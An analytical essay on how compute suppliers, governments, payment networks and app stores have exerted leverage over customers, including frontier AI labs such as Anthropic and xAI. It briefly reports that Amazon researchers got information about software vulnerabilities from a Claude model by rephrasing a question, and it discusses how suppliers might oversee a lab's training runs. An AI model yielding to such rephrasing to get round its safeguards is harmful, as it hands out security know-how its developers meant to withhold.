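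In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, two lawyers agree that nearly every hosting contract contains suspension clauses like Amazon's. One of them thinks that current events and public relations plainly spurred Amazon's decision. Goldman adds that Amazon ran legal risks by continuing to serve Parler once it knew what users were posting, including possible federal prosecution. Within a few days, the riot had therefore made it riskier for Amazon to keep serving Parler, while dropping it still meant losing only one small customer.

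Parler soon had a basic website running again through DDoS-Guard, a company with Russian owners, but restoring the social network took five weeks. Matze said that Parler had depended heavily on Amazon's engineering and that the suspension had deterred other suppliers. The network returned on 15 February with new rules for removing incitement, hosted by a small American company called SkySilk.

Goldman concluded that businesses should never rely on one supplier for something essential, and OpenAI and Anthropic now use several. But Parler, a social network, needed only ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, and still took five weeks to find some. The earlier illustration gave a lab six months to replace a very large block of AI chips, which does not seem excessive by comparison.

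### Unit 8200, August and September 2025

Unit 8200 does work similar to that of the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that it had been using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The project followed a 2021 meeting between Satya Nadella and the unit's commander, and people inside the unit summed up the project's ambition as "a million calls an hour". Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, recounts that the unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to store so many calls itself. AI labs depend on their cloud suppliers for much the same reason.

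Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military that year, after complaints from employees and reports in the press. It interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence the military had broken its terms of service. It cautioned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

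The recordings, though, were on Microsoft's machines in the Netherlands. Microsoft told the Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. Some of its staff may have known more. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried that employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters. Several of the people who managed the unit's projects had served in it or were reservists.

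On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the Guardian's claims. The investigators examined Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, emails and internal messages, but never opened the unit's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, thanked the newspaper because some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

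Microsoft's business records were thus enough to support a specific accusation, but the earlier review of similar material had not produced one. Similarly, an AI lab's supplier could probably check its billing and usage records if it were told which training run to look for, but would probably not know where to start if it had only a general concern.

Smith told employees on 25 September, 50 days after the report, that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. This was the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*. The military kept the rest of its business with Microsoft. The company was still supplying the defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation,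 when it published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026.

### Whether the data had already gone

The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, well before Microsoft disabled anything. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian story reprinted in the Irish Examiner. Amazon did not comment. Its cloud would have suited the unit because the Nimbus contract reportedly forbids Amazon to suspend Israel's service. Israeli officials, who had reason to play down any damage, told local media that the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up its data, and that the military's operations had not suffered.

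The recordings came to as much as 8,000 terabytes. If the unit moved all of them in the nine days between the Guardian's report and the start of Microsoft's second review, it needed an average speed of

*8,000 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 777,600 seconds ≈ 82 gigabits per second*

The transfer was about eighty times as fast as a very good home internet connection running nonstop, so Microsoft could presumably have noticed it in its routine traffic measurements.

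In a complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator in December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleged that Microsoft helped the unit move its data by raising the military's storage quotas, and only then opened its investigation. Without the higher quotas, the complaint alleged, the unit could not have moved so much data so quickly (The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025)). The complaint relies partly on claims by Microsoft employees, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Microsoft disputes the allegations and says that customers control their own data. The regulator confirmed that it was assessing the complaint.

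Even by Microsoft's account, Unit 8200 had seven weeks to move its data out. A lab could copy its model weights much faster, because they take up far less space than millions of phone calls, but it would still need somewhere to run them. A few hundred thousand AI chips are harder to replace than storage, so a cutoff could hurt a lab that relied on one supplier much more than Microsoft's cutoff seems to have hurt Unit 8200.

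Microsoft may not have been trying to change the unit's conduct. It gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services within the rules, but no published account describes a demand that the unit stop recording calls. Smith wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. A supplier with that view can be satisfied once the work it objects to moves to another company's machines. If a lab's supplier took the same view of a dangerous training run, the lab might move the run to another cloud company.

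Berger is more hopeful about suppliers. He argues that courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, so technology companies can be a useful check on surveillance. But he also expects that if companies cut agencies off more often, the agencies may stop relying on them.

### What employees achieved

Microsoft employees had been protesting for months before the Guardian's report. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid wanted the company to end all work for the Israeli military. Police arrested 20 people on Microsoft's campus on 20 August, GeekWire reported, and seven more the following week after they occupied Smith's office (Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025)). Current and former employees were among those arrested both times. Microsoft fired four workers over the protests, according to The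 Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel*.

The group called the September decision "an unprecedented, but insufficient, win" and said its pressure had made the decision possible. Microsoft officials had called the group's actions a distraction from the investigation. The order of events gives each side some support. Employees' complaints helped prompt the May review, but that review cleared the military, and Microsoft disabled services only after journalists had published specific evidence. The protests probably made it harder for Microsoft to let the second review stall. Smith addressed his announcement to employees, writing that he knew many of them cared about the issue.

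Employees may have mattered more as sources than as protesters. Smith said that the Guardian had relied "in part" on people outside Microsoft, which suggests that it also had sources inside. Microsoft has since given staff a way to anonymously report concerns about how customers use its technology. A cloud company's engineer who runs the machines a lab rents could notice something alarming that billing records don't show, and might report it through a similar channel.

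Workers at other suppliers have had mixed results:

- In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse the next year.
- In January 2021 a group of Amazon employees publicly called on the company to drop Parler, a day or so before it did.
- In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, and kept the contract.

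Google gave up Project Maven, which was worth a few million dollars to it at the time, and kept Nimbus, which is worth about $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together. The size of the contracts may not be the only reason, since Google may also have become less tolerant of protest between 2018 and 2024. Still, the difference suggests that employees would struggle to make their company drop a lab that owes it $100 billion.

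Shareholders have had less effect. In December 2025 Microsoft's investors rejected a proposal that would have required the company to assess its human rights checks, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*. A new proposal, circulated by the faith-based campaign group IPJC (2026), points out that the Guardian identified the misuse when Microsoft's own checks had not. In August 2026 the organisers of the employees' campaign were still demanding that Microsoft cut its remaining ties, as KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports.

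### Other cutoffs

Three more cases help show how typical Parler and Unit 8200 were. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, days after the site began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. In July 2021 Amazon closed accounts linked to NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus spyware can take over a phone. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other office services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara.

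| Customer and supplier | Trigger | Who pressed | Size to the supplier | Time from exposure to action | Substitute | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, Amazon, 2010 | Leaked US cables | Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman | Negligible | 3 days | A Swedish host, almost at once | WikiLeaks kept publishing |
| Parler, Amazon, 2021 | Posts inciting violence, then the Capitol riot | The public and some Amazon employees | Small | 4 days after the riot | Another US host, after 5 weeks | New moderation rules |
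| NSO Group, Amazon, 2021 | Evidence of spyware aimed at journalists and activists | Amnesty International and news outlets | Small | 1 day | Probably, as it already used other hosts | NSO stayed in business |
| Nayara Energy, Microsoft, 2025 | EU sanctions | The EU, through its sanctions | Small | 4 days | An Indian email company | Microsoft restored service in about a week, after Nayara sued |
| Unit 8200, Microsoft, 2025 | Evidence of mass surveillance | Journalists, employees and investors | Small | 50 days | Reportedly planned to use Amazon | Some services lost, most kept |

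Amazon denied that it had dropped WikiLeaks because of the senator, and said the site had broken Amazon's terms by publishing material it had no rights to. The single day listed for NSO Group makes Amazon's response look faster than it was. The news site Motherboard published evidence in May 2020 that NSO was using Amazon's servers, but Amazon closed the accounts only 14 months later, after Amnesty and a group of newspapers published a much larger investigation.

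Outsiders exposed the problem in every case except Nayara's, where a legal decision triggered the cutoff. Even the complaints Amazon passed on to Parler began as reports Amazon had received. None of these suppliers is known to have discovered the misconduct by monitoring the customer's machines.

All five customers were also small relative to the supplier, so no cloud company in the table gave up anything close to what it would lose by cutting off a frontier lab. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Israel's defence ministry had a three-year, $133 million contract with Microsoft. That is about $44 million a year, or less than 0.02% of Microsoft's revenue, and Microsoft disabled only part of the service. OpenAI provides about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

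Amazon removed Parler and WikiLeaks completely, while Microsoft left the Israeli military with most of its services and soon reconnected Nayara. A supplier may go further when it has less business to protect, but five cases are too few to establish that. The difference could equally reflect how Amazon and Microsoft usually act, or the fact that the Israeli ministry had many harmless uses for Microsoft's products while Parler had only one service to shut down.

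The timing of these cases is more discouraging for anyone who hopes a supplier would stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model, because each supplier acted only after the conduct had begun. Amazon acted against Parler after the riot, and Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 after the unit had been storing calls for about three years. WikiLeaks had already published cables, and NSO's customers had already used the spyware, by the time their suppliers acted. A supplier would have to stop a dangerous release before anyone was hurt, on evidence that the lab would dispute, and none of these cases is a precedent for that.

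### Frontier labs and the cases nobody recorded

No supplier of compute is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab because of its conduct. The nearest case involved access to a model rather than to compute. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing and for comparing models. OpenAI did not need Claude to train or run its own models, and the dispute was about competition, so the case is weak evidence of whether a cloud company would cut off a lab on safety grounds.

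Only a handful of companies have rented compute to a frontier lab on a large scale, and most of those relationships are a few years old. Few cutoffs would therefore be on record even if suppliers were fairly willing to make them. A supplier may also have threatened a cutoff and got what it wanted without carrying it out.

The five cutoffs are also a biased sample, because they include only cases made public by journalists, lawsuits or the customers themselves. A cloud company can decline to renew a contract without explaining why, and a customer that loses its supplier may not want its own clients to know. Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a cutoff happened. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended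 services to the court.

Suppliers can also quietly ignore their own rules. Goldman recalls that about twenty years before the Parler case, AT&T privately agreed to overlook a customer's spam, which its policy banned. By his account, AT&T took the customer offline when the agreement became public. If the agreement had stayed secret, a researcher counting cutoffs would have recorded a strict policy and a customer that appeared to follow it.

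Amazon's early warnings to Parler became public mainly because Parler sued. If Parler had hired enough moderators in December 2020, Amazon would have changed a customer's conduct and hardly anyone outside the two companies would have known. A supplier could not easily hide a large cutoff of a lab, though, because the lab's users would notice the outage, and a publicly traded supplier would probably have to tell investors it had lost such a large customer.

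## When governments pressed the labs

The US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic twice in 2026. In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use of its model, Claude, and the defence secretary announced a ban that could have cut off the company's rented computing power. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic directly to keep two new models away from foreigners. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon but obeyed the Commerce Department's order the evening it arrived.

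### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

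The Pentagon could threaten to stop buying from Anthropic, but it was a small customer. Its contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter. That was roughly 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made a much larger threat. Unless Anthropic agreed by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

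The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### What the ban would have done to Anthropic's compute

A supply-chain designation normally keeps a company's products out of government systems. Hegseth's wording also covered companies that sell to Anthropic. Anthropic's suppliers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the military. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Lawfare, a legal affairs website, that on the broadest reading the ban was "effectively a death sentence", because Anthropic would lose its computing power.

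Owning its data centres would not have fully protected Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) notes that Nvidia, which sells Anthropic essential chips, also does business with the military. Amazon and Google each owned at least 10% of the lab's stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said that both companies and Nvidia would have to sell their stakes if Hegseth got his way, and called the move "attempted corporate murder" (Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026)).

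The formal documents, dated 3 March, were much narrower. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from supplying the military's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Section 4713 lets an agency refuse to buy from a company and stop its contractors from using that company for the agency's work. So a contractor could not build Claude into software for the Army, but neither law stopped Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic.

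The designation's scope was partly unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei said the designation covered only Claude's use as a "direct part of" military contracts. Microsoft complained that contractors still didn't know whether they could use Claude for purposes incidental to their military work.

### How the suppliers responded

Amazon, Google and Microsoft told customers within days that Claude would remain available outside defence work, according to The Decoder. Microsoft (2026) also supported Anthropic in court, asking the judge in a 10 March brief to pause the designation. It complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given contractors no time. It also warned that the government might still ban commercial dealings with Anthropic, as Hegseth had said it would.

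Microsoft said that it too opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or letting machines start a war on their own, but its main concern was commercial. It had built Claude into products it sold to the military and others, and removing Claude would be expensive. The brief discussed those products but did not mention the servers that Microsoft rents to Anthropic.

No supplier is known to have stopped renting compute to Anthropic because of Hegseth's announcement. Amazon and Google expanded their arrangements with the lab in April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX and two other companies on its classified networks, as PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reports. Five days later SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, although a literal reading of Hegseth's ban would have barred a company with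 a Pentagon agreement from doing so.

Some of Anthropic's customers were more easily frightened than Amazon and Google, which had far more at stake in the company. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and many defence contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-military agency. These customers could replace Claude fairly easily.

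Enforcing the ban would also have hurt the Pentagon. If the cloud companies had refused to drop Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to stop doing business with some of its most important technology suppliers. The companies may have guessed that the Pentagon would not go that far.

The suppliers' behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a lawful order. A court blocked the ban after 27 days, and before that a government lawyer had conceded that Hegseth's post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global. The suppliers did not defy the formal designation, since they kept Claude available only outside defence work. They would probably obey an order to stop renting servers to Anthropic if their lawyers thought it was valid.

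### Two courts, two designations

In California, Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

Lin called the ban on contractors' dealings a "secondary boycott", meaning an attempt to hurt a company by threatening those who trade with it. The government had never withdrawn the ban, though it conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still have enforced it by quietly refusing future contracts to companies that ignored it. A government could press a cloud company in the same way without legal authority, and outsiders might never find out.

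The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

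Differences between the two laws may partly explain the results. Section 3252 is about sabotage by an "adversary", while Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person". Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an adversary. The judges also saw the facts differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation in question.

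Neither ruling cancels the other. The government argues that the designations are "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the court's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

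Whatever the full court decides, Anthropic can keep renting compute, because the surviving designation restricts purchases from Anthropic, not sales to it. The ruling could matter more to cloud companies as contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. A cloud company that insisted on its right to suspend the military's service for misuse might now worry about being designated too.

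### Pressure to remove a safeguard

In this dispute, the government was pressing Anthropic to remove limits that Anthropic considered necessary for safety. If Hegseth's ban had been lawful, Anthropic's dependence on rented compute would have made those limits much harder to keep. People who want suppliers to restrain labs usually imagine a reckless lab and a cautious outsider instead.

Hegseth disagreed, arguing that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use their tools and that the law already limits what they may do. Many people would accept that principle even if they disliked his methods. But anyone who wants a government to have power over a lab's compute has to consider what future governments might use that power to demand.

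Anthropic kept both limits, and the financial damage was small. The Next Web judged in May that the commercial consequences had been negligible so far; the company's valuation had risen from $380 billion in February to about $900 billion. The court's injunction helped, since Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models. In October, Anthropic still warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the cases ended (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

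### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in the second week of June. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company not to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, according to Kahn (2026). Late that night Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

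The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce notify a company by private letter that a particular activity needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

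The order targeted foreigners, as did the 2024 identity rule for cloud customers, which never took effect. American customers lost access to the models only because of how Anthropic complied. A lab that already verified citizenship could have kept serving Americans. The order apparently did nothing to stop Anthropic from training its next model on the chips it rented.

Amazon, a supplier, seems to have played a part without threatening to withhold anything. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays media reports that Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its release and found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They reportedly took this finding to the White House, and the order followed. Some reports suggest that they told Anthropic first.

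If those reports are right, Amazon learned about the flaw by using the model, as any customer could have, not by monitoring Anthropic's servers. It then informed the government, and no report mentions a threat to suspend Anthropic's service. Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed, but it also sells competing models, and analysts who spoke to Roytburg suspected it did not mind seeing Anthropic have a setback.

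The flaw's severity is disputed. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said other companies' models could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that can write secure code.

Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The models returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The government had withheld permission the lab needed to serve its customers, and the lab had changed its product. That is better evidence of leverage over safety than anything known about a compute supplier. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe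 releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Requests and voluntary commitments

The government has also got results by asking. An executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement under which labs would give officials access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its newest models, so it had good reason to take the request seriously. An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaimed one.

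On 29 September AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

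Google, SpaceX and Nvidia also supply other labs, but the reported commitments concern how each company manages its own AI. They do not include inspecting or refusing customers. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies.

### How the measures compare

| Measure in 2026 | Aimed at | Legal basis | Speed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, February | Military contractors, including compute suppliers | None, as the government conceded | Immediate on paper, until a court blocked it after 27 days | Some customers looked for alternatives; no supplier is known to have left |
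| Supply-chain designations, March | The Pentagon's own purchasing and its contractors | Sections 3252 and 4713 | The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude | The Pentagon moved most of its AI work elsewhere; Anthropic kept its limits |
| Export-control order, June | Anthropic | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | Hours | Two models offline for 19 days; Anthropic added safeguards |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | None; voluntary | Before full release | OpenAI limited the initial release |
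| White House commitments, September | AI companies | None; voluntary | First deadline after three months | Safety teams and auditors due by 31 December |

Only the February ban would have worked through compute suppliers, and almost by accident. Hegseth banned all trade with Anthropic without mentioning compute, but Anthropic's largest suppliers were military contractors.

### Whether direct authority makes suppliers unnecessary

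The June order is strong evidence that a government doesn't need to go through suppliers. Commerce sent one letter to Anthropic, and the models were offline that night. Commerce could name the two models it was worried about, whereas a supplier can cut off only a whole account. If the government had gone through suppliers, it would also have had to get all of Anthropic's suppliers to comply. Commerce could have sent the same letter to a lab that owned all its chips.

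The usual reply is that a lab might one day defy such an order. If Anthropic had left Fable on sale, the government could have sought fines, criminal charges or a court order, but all of these take time. Anthropic's computing suppliers could have switched off the machines within minutes. Their usage records could also help officials check whether a large training run had stopped.

This is a reasonable case for having suppliers as a backup, but open defiance seems unlikely from an American company. Courts can reach its executives, offices and bank accounts, and Anthropic complied within hours with an order it thought was mistaken. A lab is more likely to break an order secretly, for example by continuing to use a forbidden model for its own research. Suppliers would be less helpful then, because they cannot normally tell one model from another.

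The government would also need legal authority over the suppliers. Commerce could perhaps have sent a similar letter telling Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its own cloud service, to stop serving foreigners. That would have closed one sales channel without affecting the servers Anthropic rents. No American law clearly lets officials order a cloud company to stop renting servers to an American lab, though a court order can bind companies that knowingly help a customer violate it.

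Until a court ruled, the suppliers would have had to decide for themselves whether the government's order was valid. They faced a similar question in February, when Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, and they kept Anthropic as a customer.

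## Payment networks, app stores and domain registrars compared

Companies that handle payments, distribute apps or register domain names refuse customers far more often than compute suppliers do. Policy researchers call such a service a chokepoint when many businesses need it and few companies provide it, which makes a refusal hard to get around. People who hope a cloud company could police a frontier lab often have such services in mind. In January 2026, Apple used its app store to make a frontier lab change a product.

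### How card networks reach a merchant

A shop that takes cards has a contract with a bank, called an acquirer, rather than with Visa or Mastercard. It usually signs up through a payment processor such as Stripe. The acquirer has agreed to follow the card network's rules. If the shop breaks one, the network can fine the acquirer, which normally recovers the money from the shop and may close its account. An acquirer that closes an account for a serious breach must also add the shop to MATCH, Mastercard's blacklist. Other acquirers check the list before taking on a customer, and entries stay on it for five years.

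Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 bars illegal sales, and also legal ones that Mastercard decides, at its sole discretion, could damage its brand.

In December 2010, within a week of WikiLeaks losing its hosting, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to it. WikiLeaks replaced its host almost at once, but it said the payment blockade cost it 95% of its income, and in October 2011 it temporarily suspended publishing to raise money. No court had ordered the blockade, and the US Treasury said it had no grounds to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list. In 2013 Iceland's supreme court ruled that Visa's local partner had broken its contract and ordered it to resume payments.

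The networks got a bigger change from Pornhub. On 4 December 2020 a New York Times column described videos of child abuse on the site. Visa and Mastercard stopped payments on 10 December, and four days later Pornhub took down every video from an unverified user, about 10 million in all. Pornhub had already banned new uploads from unverified users before the payments stopped, so the column was partly responsible for the changes. Mastercard then required banks, from October 2021, to make sure that any adult site they served verified the age and identity of the people shown and reviewed material before publishing it.

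### Steam, itch.io and Civitai

In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout pressed payment companies over games depicting rape and incest. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports that Steam, the largest store for PC games, removed some adult games and told developers to comply with the standards of payment processors and banks. Days later a smaller store, itch.io, hid much of its adult catalogue from search.

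Mastercard denied having required any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had spoken to the acquirers and processors, and that the processors had then rejected Valve's policy of selling any legal game. In its statement in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), Valve added that the processors had cited rule 5.12.7 and that Mastercard had refused to talk to Valve directly. Both statements could be literally true, because the network never needs to contact the merchant.

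Steam could comply without losing much money, since the banned games were presumably a tiny part of its sales. Civitai, a website where people share AI models and generate images, had a harder choice because many of its users came for pornography. According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all pornography or lose card payments. It offered to do less, and in April it banned depictions of incest and self-harm, among other things (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). The processor left anyway on 22 May, a day earlier than it had warned, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025).

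That week Civitai also banned models designed to imitate real people, which users had relied on to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company blamed new laws as well as the processors. Civitai had hoped to accept cards again within a month, but it could not do so until October, and then only on a separate site without pornography. The number of users buying its credits fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

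Civitai had already lost a compute supplier. In December 2023, OctoML was generating Civitai's images on servers it rented from Amazon. After journalists reported that some of the images could count as child abuse material, OctoML filtered them and then stopped working with Civitai. Civitai had added its own safeguards on the day of the report, before OctoML acted. By that Saturday, it had found a possible replacement and told users that sexual images "could be back as soon as tomorrow", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

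Civitai expected to replace its compute within days but went without card payments for almost five months, mostly because OctoML's refusal bound only OctoML, while any payment processor Civitai approached had to worry about the same card networks' rules. A competing site, Tensor.Art, came under the same pressure in July 2025 and restricted pornography and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A frontier lab would find compute much harder to replace than Civitai did.

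Users copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, so these models remained available despite pressure from card companies (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

### App stores

Apple's staff review every new iPhone app and every update before release. They can reject one version, remove the app or close the developer's account. In most countries iPhone owners can install apps only from Apple's store. Google runs a similar store for Android phones, though Android users can install apps from elsewhere with some effort. Removing an app usually stops new downloads and updates but leaves existing copies working.

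On 13 August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to Fortnite to avoid Apple's 30% commission. Apple and Google removed the game from their app stores the same day, and Epic sued both. A judge let Apple keep Fortnite out but stopped it from cutting off Epic's Unreal Engine, software that many other developers used in their own games. A lab could similarly argue that a cloud company should not close the lab's account, because doing so would interrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong.

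Apple kept Fortnite out of its American app store for almost five years. Epic could afford to wait, since trial evidence showed that iPhones and iPads had brought in only about 7% of the game's revenue. Apple largely won at trial in 2021, but the judge ordered it to let apps point customers to other ways of paying, and in April 2025 she found that it had wilfully disobeyed. Apple had to change its rules, and Fortnite returned on 20 May 2025.

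### Apple's private threat to xAI

The dispute over xAI's chatbot Grok is more relevant here because xAI is a frontier lab. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok on X, Musk's social network, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem (Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google*). A few days later, 28 campaign groups sent Google a similar demand, arguing in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026) that Grok plainly broke the app store's policy.

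Apple said little in public, but on 30 January it explained its actions to the senators in a letter. NBC News published details of the letter in April. Apple had found X and Grok in breach of its guidelines and asked their developers for a plan to improve moderation. It rejected the first update to Grok because the changes "didn't go far enough". It accepted the next version of X but rejected Grok again. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes the letter's warning that xAI must make more changes "or the app could be removed from the App Store". Apple approved a later version of Grok.

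During the dispute, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits to pictures of real people, and blocked some image generation in certain countries. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* suggests that Apple's demands help explain these changes. But Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations, so nobody can say how much Apple contributed.

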